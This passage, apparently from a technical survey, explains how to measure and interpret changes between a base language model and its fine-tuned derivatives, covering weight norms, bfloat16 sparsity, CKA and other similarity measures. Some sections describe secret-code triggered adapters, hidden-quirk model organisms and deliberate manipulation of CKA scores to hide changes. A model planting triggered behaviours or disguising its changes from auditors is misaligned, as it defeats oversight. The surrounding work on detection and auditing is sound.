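The rank of $\Delta W$, the number of independent directions in which $\Delta W x$ can point, is meant to capture how varied the change is. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes by a Frobenius norm of 1. If the change has rank 1, its spectral norm is also 1, but if it is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, its spectral norm is only 1/64. A low-rank adapter can therefore shift some activations much more than a diffuse change with the same Frobenius norm.

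The exact rank of the weight change is not much use for downloaded models. Saving a model in a 16-bit format rounds every weight, and the rounding errors are spread across all directions, so a rank-8 LoRA merged into the weights will usually look like a full-rank change. A better measure is the number of directions needed to account for, say, 99% of the change's squared norm.

All of these measures treat every weight alike, although a model's outputs depend on some weights far more than others. The Fisher-weighted norm multiplies each squared change by the sensitivity of the outputs to that weight:

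$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_{\text{Fisher}} = \sqrt{\sum_i F_i \, \Delta\theta_i^2} \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a single weight. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) estimate $F_i$ in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* by using the model to generate answers to a set of prompts, computing the derivative of each answer's log-probability with respect to each weight, and averaging the squared derivatives over the answers. For a small change in the weights, half the squared norm approximates the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, provided the effects of different weights don't reinforce or cancel each other.

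Many weights have a very small $F_i$. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weights that affect all the likely next tokens in the same way. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally has almost no effect on the choice between them.

These measures all need both models' weights, so they don't work on a model that a company offers only through an online service. The matrices must also have the same shape. A laptop can compute the Frobenius norm by loading one matrix at a time. The spectral norm takes somewhat more arithmetic, but neither norm needs data. Fisher weighting needs prompts and enough hardware to compute gradients for the whole model. Its result depends on the prompts, since a weight that matters only for French will have an $F_i$ near zero on English mathematics problems.

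### A fine-tune that moved 0.44%

*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) reports an unusually complete set of distances for Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions about a text in a single pass. The released weights have a norm of 1427.2. Fine-tuning on 2,818 examples moved them by 6.34, or 0.44% of that norm, and accuracy on held-out questions rose from 72.9% to 92.6%.

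Random variation in training gives a baseline for judging whether 6.34 is large. Khan and colleagues repeated the fine-tune with three other random seeds. The four resulting models had accuracies between 91.0% and 92.6%, but the distances between them ranged from 6.61 to 6.82, with an average of about 6.7. That average is the noise floor for this recipe, so a distance of 6.7 between two fine-tunes of Laya is no evidence that their training differed in anything but the seed.

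The four models are farther from each other than the fine-tune is from its starting point because the angles between their moves are wide. Two moves of length $d$ with a cosine of $c$ between them end up $d\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart, which is more than $d$ whenever $c$ is below 0.5. The cosine between seeds averaged 0.42, so the formula gives a distance of 6.8, close to what Khan and colleagues measured.

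This noise floor applies to comparisons between two fine-tunes. The fine-tune's distance from its base, 6.34, is below the floor, even though accuracy rose by almost 20 points. Measuring a floor for the distance from the base would require a fine-tune that teaches the model nothing. Training the base model on more text of the kind it has already seen, with the same learning rate and number of steps as the original fine-tune, could approximate this.

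Even between fine-tunes, ability can differ greatly when the distance is close to the noise floor. Khan and colleagues trained one specialist on extra examples with scrambled names for the answer options, so that it would rely on the descriptions instead. Its distance from the plain fine-tune was 7.26, only 1.08 times the average distance between seeds. On a test with swapped names, it scored 82.3%, while the three other plain seeds scored between 36% and 45%.

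Most of that 7.26 is noise. Khan and colleagues trained the specialist again with another seed and compared the directions in which the extra examples had moved the weights. The cosine between the two directions was 0.04, and from this they estimate that about 3% of the squared length comes from the recipe. Unrelated pairs had a cosine of 0.02, so 3% may be too high. At 3%, the part that carries the skill would have a length of about 1.3.

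Much of the norm can also come from layers that don't carry the new skill on their own. Laya's output layers have 6% of the weights but account for about half of the specialists' squared change. When Khan and colleagues copied only those layers from a specialist into the plain fine-tune, it gained none of the specialist's skill. They had trained the output layers at four times the learning rate of the rest, which is probably why those layers changed so much.

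Ability also does not grow in proportion to distance. A model halfway along the straight line between the released weights and the fine-tuned weights had 85% of the gain in accuracy.

Laya is small and its training data are synthetic, so there is no reason to expect 0.44% or 1.08 to mean the same thing for Llama. But with Llama too, it makes sense to train the same derivative more than once before interpreting a distance.

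### Same outputs, different weights

Different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 3 and 4, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight of 2. For the input (1, 1) it outputs 7 × 2 = 14. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one gives 14 × 1 = 14, and the two versions agree on every other input as well. Yet the norm of the weights nearly doubles, from 5.4 to 10.0, and the distance between the two versions is 5.1. The relative norm of the change is therefore 95%, even though the function is the same.

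Most current language models use a gated version of this unit, where the same rescaling works on one of the two sets of incoming weights. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to move weights this way, because the training signal is zero along any direction that leaves the outputs unchanged. The problem is more likely to arise in models whose weights were rescaled on purpose, which some compression methods do before rounding.

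Fisher weighting only partly solves the rescaling problem. A full Fisher matrix, with an entry for every pair of weights, would give zero for a small rescaling, but it is far too big to compute for a large model. The usual version keeps only one number per weight, so it penalizes both the increase in the incoming weights and the decrease in the outgoing ones, even though their effects cancel.

Small or simple changes can also have large effects. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,760 adapters of rank 1, the lowest rank a change can have. Each adapter made the model bring up a different topic, such as basketball, when a message began with a secret code, and answer normally otherwise. All 4,760 adapters have the same rank, so rank can't be used to identify which behaviour an adapter installs.

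Models can learn the same skill while their weights move very different distances. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, and it scored about the same whether all its weights were free or all but a random 1% were frozen. The frozen runs used a learning rate 100 times higher, and Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes, moves each free weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Each step in the frozen runs was therefore about ten times as long in Frobenius norm, because a hundredth as many weights moved a hundred times as far. This is an estimate from the training settings, not a measured distance, but if the total distances differ by a similar amount, the norm is a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

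### Sparse in bfloat16, dense in float32

Another way to measure the change is to count how many weights changed at all. The count depends heavily on the number format. Developers usually publish models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is roughly 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, Adam would need about 26 steps in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value.

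Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format in which such small changes do add up, and rounds that copy to bfloat16 each time it runs the model. Miahi and Belilovsky followed five models through reinforcement learning. At each training step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared formats on Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are the shares of weights that changed each time the training machines sent an update to the machines running the model:

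| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

More weights change over a whole training run, because the small steps accumulate in the float32 copy. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the bfloat16 weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the sparsity to the low learning rates that reinforcement learning needs to stay stable.

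The sparsity is real for someone who downloads the bfloat16 file, because those weights are identical to the base model's and the fine-tuned model runs on them. But the match doesn't show that training never updated them.

### Does reinforcement learning train a small subnetwork?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning in ten published models. They argued that all the learning happens in the remaining weights, which form a subnetwork. To test this, they trained the starting model again with every weight frozen except those that had changed in the original run. In one case, the new model scored 72.2% on a mathematics benchmark, against 69.8% for the original run, and 90.5% of its weights ended up the same as the original run's, or all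 of them with a tolerance of 0.0001.

The match at the looser tolerance is weak evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports two reinforcement-learning runs, on models with 14 and 32 billion weights, in which no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. In a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.01, that limit is 0.0001, so the model before reinforcement learning would have matched the trained one too.

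The original count can also miss changes to small weights, because its tolerance of 0.00001 is larger than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values around 0.001. Zhu and colleagues used a test equivalent to exact equality and found less sparsity in recent models than the earlier figures suggested.

Shenfeld and colleagues gave the most direct reply by repeating their reinforcement learning in float32. The models performed identically, and the sparsity disappeared. This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that most weights receive no training signal, although some weights could still matter more than others.

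Zhu and colleagues think precision can't be the whole explanation, because the software accumulates updates in float32. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. On their account, the structure of the pretrained model steers updates towards certain regions, and rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. Some of the overlap could also come from rounding, though, because rounding hides changes to large weights more than changes to small ones, and all five runs started with the same large weights.

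Experiments disagree on whether it matters which weights are trained. Adewuyi and colleagues trained 20 random subsets, each containing 1% of the weights and hardly overlapping with the others, and nearly all of them matched full training. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) found that the choice did matter for on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token. On reasoning problems, full training reached 35.5%, training only the weights that full training had changed reached 35.1%, and training an equally large random subset reached 32.9%. The learning rate may explain the disagreement, since Adewuyi and colleagues raised it for their random subsets, while *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* kept the settings of full training.

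Zhang and colleagues used Fisher values to choose which weights to train before training began. Training only the top 0.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's weights recovered 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% recovered 99%. Both did much better than random subsets of the same size. Some weights therefore seem better to train than others, but a random selection can probably also work if it is large enough and the steps are long enough.

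The training algorithm affects the count too. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with plain gradient descent. AdamW left 91.3% of the weights unchanged, and plain gradient descent left 99.99% unchanged. The average benchmark scores were nearly the same, at 55.6 for AdamW and 55.8 for plain gradient descent. The rank of the change was 88% of the maximum with AdamW and 26% with plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics suggests a reason. A weight with a small Fisher value tends to receive a small gradient, so plain gradient descent barely moves it. AdamW divides each update by the usual size of that weight's gradient, so it moves such weights almost as far as those with large Fisher values.

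The share of changed weights therefore depends on the number format, tolerance, learning rate and training algorithm. It probably works as a measure of drift only among derivatives made with the same settings.

### Reading the content of a weight difference

Some researchers try to find out what a weight difference does instead of how big it is. Goel and colleagues use a method called diff interpretation tuning to get a fine-tuned model to describe its own fine-tuning. They make thousands of fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known change, and then train a single extra LoRA adapter. Adding this adapter to any of the fine-tunes should make it correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" They hope the adapter will also work on fine-tunes that weren't used to train it.

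Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of their secret-code models and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. The adapter scored 4.76, and a baseline that asked the fine-tuned models 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter scored nearly as well when the secret code was an invisible character, which never appeared in its training. It also worked on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

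The main limitation is that each adapter handles only one kind of task. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to reconstruct the headline behind a set of news stories, and it did that well, but an adapter trained for either task was essentially useless for the other. Users therefore have to know what kind of change to look for. The test models were also simple, with one fact to report about each, whereas a real derivative may have changed in dozens of ways. Making an adapter takes thousands of training runs, but the same adapter could then be used on all compatible derivatives of its base model.

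A simpler approach, weight arithmetic, takes the difference in weights between a fine-tune and its starting point, often called a task vector, and adds it to another model. Khan and colleagues subtracted the plain fine-tune's weights from the scrambled-names specialist's and added the result to two plain fine-tunes trained with other seeds. Scores on the swapped-names test rose from 37.1% to 79.8% for one and from 44.8% to 80.5% for the other. Across the four specialist skills they tried, the average share of the gain that transferred ranged from 61% to 103%, even though nearly all of the vector was seed noise.

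Adding several differences at once works less well. When Khan and colleagues added all four specialists' differences at full strength, the model kept 42% of the gains on average and lost 9 points of general accuracy. At quarter strength, it kept 52% and lost no general accuracy. Training a single model on all the data worked better than either. Weight arithmetic can confirm that a difference contains a skill only if there is already a test for it.

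Comparing the direction of a difference with the directions of known fine-tunes avoids the need for such a test, and it gave Bao and colleagues their best scores for detecting harmful training. However, subtracting the same model from two others puts that model's noise into both differences, which raises their cosine. If all three models differ only by independent noise of equal size, the expected cosine is exactly 0.5. In Khan and colleagues' results, the differences between the specialists and the plain fine-tune had an average cosine of 0.45, but two other plain seeds, measured from the same fine-tune, had a cosine of 0.50. The specialists' cosine is therefore not evidence of shared content. A cosine between weight differences needs a baseline from models that have nothing in common except the starting point. Bao and colleagues had one, because they scored harmless fine-tunes alongside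 the harmful ones.

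## Comparing activations: CKA and its alternatives

Researchers can also compare the two models' activations. The best-known score for this is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It was designed to compare networks trained separately from scratch, and it deliberately ignores some differences that are important when one model is derived from the other.

### The same token in both models

Two networks trained from different random starting weights have no reason to use the same coordinates for the same purpose. A derivative begins with the base model's weights, so unless someone has changed its width, its coordinates start out with the same meanings. One can therefore compare the base model's activation for a token, $h$, directly with the derivative's, $h'$, using the Euclidean distance or the cosine:

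$$\frac{\lVert h' - h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} \qquad \cos(h,h') = \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

When further training moved the toy model's activation from (2, 1) to (2.2, 1), the distance was 8.9% of the original length and the cosine was 0.9993. Neither number predicts whether a probe will keep working. The move to (2, 1.6) reversed the toy probe's answer, yet its cosine of 0.98 is higher than the 0.96 for the harmless move to (12, 11).

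The assumption that the coordinates keep their meanings also needs checking. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, tested it by looking for the rotation $Q$ that best maps one model's activations onto the other's, which is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, one row per token. If fine-tuning preserved the coordinates, the best rotation should map each coordinate almost entirely to a single coordinate in the other model. Chan and colleagues scored how closely the rotation fits this pattern from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect one-to-one match. Six of seven derivatives made by reinforcement learning scored between 0.44 and 0.99. The seventh, Nvidia's ProRL, had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning and scored 0.16. A distilled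 reasoning model scored 0.11.

Those last two scores may be compatible with the cosines of 0.79 and above that Tsatsos found for distilled models, because a few large coordinates can keep a cosine high while the others change. The Procrustes score may also exaggerate the mixing, since the best rotation is poorly determined in directions where the activations hardly vary.

### Deriving linear CKA

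CKA does not rely on shared coordinates. To compute it, we first run one model on $n$ tokens and stack its activations as the rows of a matrix $X$. We do the same for the other model to get $Y$, which may have a different number of columns. We then center each column of both matrices by subtracting its average over the tokens.

The first step is to compare tokens within each model. The matrix $K = XX^\top$ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of tokens. This dot product is large and positive when the model represents the two tokens similarly. $L = YY^\top$ is the corresponding matrix for the other model.

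The second step is to compare the two matrices, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding everything up. The sum is large when the same pairs of tokens are similar in both models, and it has a convenient second form:

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij} = \operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2$$

The matrix $Y^\top X$ has one row for each coordinate of $Y$ and one column for each coordinate of $X$. For two models with 4,096 coordinates, it is 4,096 × 4,096 however many tokens they process, so a program can compute it by adding each token's contribution in turn.

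Finally, dividing by what each model would score against itself removes the effect of scale:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

This is the cosine between $K$ and $L$ when each is treated as one long list of numbers. Other ways of scoring the similarity of two tokens give other versions of CKA, but *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA to this field, found that the linear version usually gave similar results.

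Rotating all activations, multiplying them by a constant, or adding the same vector to each leaves CKA unchanged. Rotation replaces $X$ with $XQ$, which leaves $K$ the same because $QQ^\top$ is the identity. The constant cancels in the division, and centring the columns removes the added vector. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to ignore rotation because two networks can learn the same features with their neurons in a different order, and reordering is a kind of rotation. They chose not to make it ignore every invertible linear map. A measure that did so would generally give the same score to any two sets of activations once there were at least as many neurons as examples. Such a measure would also ignore how much the activations vary along one direction relative to another, which tends to be similar between training runs.

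They tested this on ten image networks that differed only in their random seed, using each measure to match every layer to the most similar layer in another network. CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation. CKA's advantage mostly disappeared on Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, where all the measures did reasonably well.

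In a derivative, the same tolerance can hide changes that break a tool. If further training rotated all the toy model's activations by 90 degrees, so that (2, 1) became (−1, 2), CKA would be exactly 1, but the probe's score would fall from 0.5 to −3.5. A rotation that large is unlikely because the later layers would have to adapt to it, though Tsatsos found smaller ones. Constant offsets are probably a more common problem. An offset doesn't lower CKA at all, but it can push many prompts over a probe's cutoff at once, as seems to have happened in Tsatsos's distilled models.

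### Replacing a feature at a CKA of 0.9999

Another formula from Kornblith and colleagues shows how much each part of the activations counts. Principal components split a set of activations into uncorrelated patterns, ordered by how much variance they account for. Let $\lambda_i$ be the size of the $i$th component, meaning its squared length over all the tokens, and let $u_i$ be its pattern over the tokens, scaled to length one. Then

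$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \, (u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

CKA weights each shared component by the product of its variances in the two models, so the weight grows with the square of the variance.

Suppose a base model has two uncorrelated features, with squared lengths 100 and 1. Fine-tuning leaves the large feature unchanged but replaces the small one with an unrelated feature. Only the large feature contributes to the numerator, so CKA is $100^2/(100^2 + 1^2) = 10000/10001$, or about 0.9999. Yet a probe that relied on the small feature would now be useless.

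Other measures give quite different values for the same change:

| Measure | After the replacement | For identical models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 1 |
| Cosine between $X$ and $Y$ as long lists | 0.990 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, relative to the squared size of $X$ | 0.020 | 0 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.5 | 1 |

The cosine and the Procrustes distance, which is the difference left after rotating one model's activations to best match the other's, weight the lost feature by its share of the variance, about 1%. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of coordinates in each model so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds a second pair, and so on. It counts every pair equally, so losing one of two features cuts the score in half. This makes CCA sensitive to small features, but also to noise. SVCCA and PWCCA are variants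 meant to limit the noise. SVCCA drops the smallest components first, and PWCCA gives more weight to pairs that account for more of the activations.

Researchers can also compare the main directions the two models use. If the columns of $V_X$ and $V_Y$ are the top $k$ principal directions of each model, the singular values of $V_X^\top V_Y$ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. In the example, if the new feature replaces the old one along the same direction, both angles are zero, because the model uses the same two directions for different content. If the new feature lies along a new direction at right angles to the others, the second angle is 90 degrees. The angles also give a bound on how stale a base-model tool can become, which helps in deciding when to refit it.

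The very large activations that Kissane and colleagues found at the start of a text and at newlines can dominate CKA. Suppose one token in a thousand has an activation that points in a direction the others don't use and is 100 times as long as they are, which is a mild ratio for a language model. If that activation is the same in both models, CKA will be about 0.99 or higher even if the models' activations on the other 999 tokens are unrelated.

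CKA also shrinks small differences, because one minus CKA is half the squared distance between the two centred similarity matrices after each is scaled to length one. *AttnDiff* (2026), a method for tracing which model another was made from, applies CKA to features derived from attention. For Llama-2-7B and a model merged from its fine-tunes, the matrices differed by 5.6% of their size, but CKA was 0.9992. The gap between 0.999 and 0.99 can therefore be important.

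Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured the practical effect of this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they compared the layer with the original, and trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between BERT models trained from different seeds.

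| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA detected the damage. The comparison is fair to all three measures, but the noise floor is too high for judging fine-tuned models, because models trained separately from scratch usually differ much more than a base model and its fine-tune do. Two fine-tunes with different seeds would give a better floor.

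In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one of five sets of recordings, CKA came close to 1 even though a classifier still decoded the monkeys' task less accurately from the artificial data than from the real recordings. In a two-dimensional example, raising CKA recovered the smaller component only at very high scores, whereas raising the Procrustes score recovered it early.

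### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour overlap is more sensitive than CKA to small features. For each token, it lists the $k$ tokens with the most similar activations in each model, then divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose the large feature in the example records only whether a text is in English or French. Within each language, the small feature determines which tokens are closest, so replacing it gives each token mostly different neighbours, while CKA stays at 0.9999.

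Chan and colleagues found a milder version of this in ProRL. Its CKA with the model it started from stayed high, but its overlap for the five nearest neighbours averaged 0.455, or about three shared neighbours out of five. The distilled model's overlap with its base was 0.052, or about half a neighbour. Some of this change in neighbours must be meaningless, since a tiny shift can swap two tokens that are almost equally close.

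It is unclear how much the rest matters. Probes for the topic of a news story transferred better to ProRL than to the distilled model. Chan and colleagues also used the same further training to turn several base models and their reinforcement-learning derivatives into embedding models, which convert whole texts into vectors for search. The two models in each pair scored within 0.2 points of each other on a large multilingual benchmark. ProRL's neighbour overlap was no higher after the extra training, which suggests that the training had not repaired the damage.

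A hybrid called CKNNA applies CKA only to pairs of tokens that are among each other's nearest neighbours. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, a pair counts only if it is close in both models. Pairs that have drifted apart are therefore excluded, and the score can stay high even if the models share few neighbours, so CKNNA should be reported with the ordinary neighbour overlap.

CKA can also fall when every token keeps its nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that changing all distances while preserving their order can lower CKA. Local measures, however, need more data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a comparison of vision models, linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a version that emphasised nearby images still varied slightly more with 30,000.

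### Outliers, rescaling and manipulation

CKA can come out very low for models that are functionally the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when two sets of $n$ activations are identical except for one point, $\hat{x}$, which moves away from the others in one set. As it moves farther, CKA approaches

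$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions that the activations occupy. With 10,000 activations, 100 effective dimensions and a point of typical length, the limit is 0.001.

They confirmed this on an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures, although a single point had to move very far to lower CKA. Moving the activations for a whole class of pictures lowered CKA at a shorter distance. They chose the direction so that no activation crossed a boundary between classes. CKA still fell to nearly zero, while the same linear classifier remained over 90% accurate on both the original and the moved activations.

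The huge activations in language models can therefore distort CKA in either direction. If both models have them, they keep the score near 1. If fine-tuning removes or moves them, the score can fall sharply even though other tokens have hardly changed. As with dictionaries, reporting the result with and without the tokens that have these activations is sensible.

Rescaling causes a similar problem. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives an example in which an invertible linear map reduces CKA to $2M/(M^2+1)$. Swapping the sizes of two features, $M$ and 1, produces this value, which is 0.02 when $M$ is 100. The next layer can undo the rescaling of a ReLU unit, as in the earlier example with incoming and outgoing weights, so CKA between the units' activations can fall without any effect on the output. Irrelevant noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity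 bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that if two networks share a $k$-dimensional signal and one of them also carries a lot of unrelated noise, CKA on $P$ inputs is at most roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$. For 10 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.03.

Davari and colleagues also manipulated CKA deliberately, by retraining an image classifier to keep its outputs while matching a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy, originally 85.9%, never fell below 85.4%. They could also make the grid of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot. They compared layers of one network rather than a base model and a derivative, but the method does not seem specific to layers. CKA is therefore weak evidence about a downloaded model whose developer might want to hide changes.

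### Too few tokens

CKA is biased upwards when there are few tokens relative to coordinates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices. When both have $p$ columns, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

Two independent sets of noise with 4,096 coordinates would have a CKA of about 0.98 on 100 prompts, 0.29 on 10,000 tokens and 0.04 on 100,000 tokens. The bias should be smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. But it makes models look more alike than they are, which is more dangerous than the opposite error when checking for drift.

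The main cause is the diagonal of each similarity matrix, which compares every token with itself. Those entries are large and positive in both models whatever the models have learned. The debiased estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted from earlier statistical work, sets the diagonals to zero and corrects the averages to match. Writing $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ for the uncentred similarity matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, it is

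$$\text{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde{K}\tilde{L}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{L}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{K}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right]$$

$$\text{debiased CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}_u(K,K)\;\text{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}$$

The numerator of the CKA fraction is known more generally as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For large models, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes HSIC on small batches and averages the results, which avoids holding all the activations in memory. Debiased scores can be slightly negative when the models are unrelated.

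Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing image networks with recordings of people's brains. They shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture. Ordinary CKA barely fell for one type of recording and stayed the same for the other, whereas debiased CKA dropped to zero. The same test works just as well on a derivative model and takes almost no extra computing. If CKA stays high when the tokens no longer match, it is not measuring shared content. Debiasing does not correct for dominant components, so CKA in the two-feature example would still be about 0.9999.

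### Benchmarks for similarity measures

Ding and colleagues built a benchmark of 30,480 examples to compare similarity measures, using networks that differ in known ways, such as random seed, layer, or the number of deleted components. For each network, they recorded how far its probe accuracy, or its accuracy on unfamiliar data, differed from a reference network's. They checked whether each similarity measure ranked the networks in the same order. CKA and the CCA measures each had clear weaknesses, while the Procrustes distance did consistently well. On one set of networks, though, no measure predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance.

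A larger benchmark, ReSi, checked more than 20 similarity measures against differences in accuracy, individual predictions and output probabilities. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), none was consistently best. A fixed cutoff for any measure is also unlikely to work everywhere. Cloos and colleagues found that a Procrustes similarity above 0.5 was enough to capture most of the task information in one set of brain recordings, but another set required more than 0.8.

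When comparing a base model with its derivative, it is reasonable to report the Procrustes distance, nearest-neighbour overlap and the direct token-by-token distance alongside debiased CKA. In one of Cloos and colleagues' datasets, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA but not the reverse, so CKA may add little when the Procrustes distance is small.

### Reading what a fine-tune was about

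The constant offset that CKA discards can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on something specific, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice, or a game with a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they took the difference between the two models' activations for each of the first five tokens and averaged it over the samples.

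They interpreted the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, and looked at which tokens the model predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Second, they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky investments recommended high-growth stocks.

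Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what each model had been trained on. When the agent could also ask the models five questions, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activation differences identified the subject for 39%.

The offset seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve by representing baking all the time. The researchers tested this in three models by replacing the part of each activation along the offset with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Mixing in one unrelated example for every ten weakened the traces considerably.

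Model organisms are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can test whether interpretability methods find it. If narrow training makes the behaviour unusually easy to find, the tests overstate how well the methods work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this with 61 models made from two 1-billion-parameter base models. Each of the 61 models had one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed the quirk about equally often.

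Even so, the quirks were much easier to read in some versions than in others. One of the reading tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These are the average rates at which it led to the right answer:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods, averaged | 41.1% |
| Quirk added to the data for the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
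| Trained on answers written by a model with the quirk | 16.3% |
| The same, where the other model had learned it from preference data | 5.6% |

Preference data here means pairs of answers with one marked as better. The models in the last two rows learned from answers by a model of a different family, which expressed the quirk in its ordinary writing style. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that such answers lack the unnatural style of purpose-made training data, which may partly explain why the usual test models are easy to read. In another comparison, submarine models trained on synthetic data were less readable than those trained on data from existing sources, although both mentioned submarines equally often.

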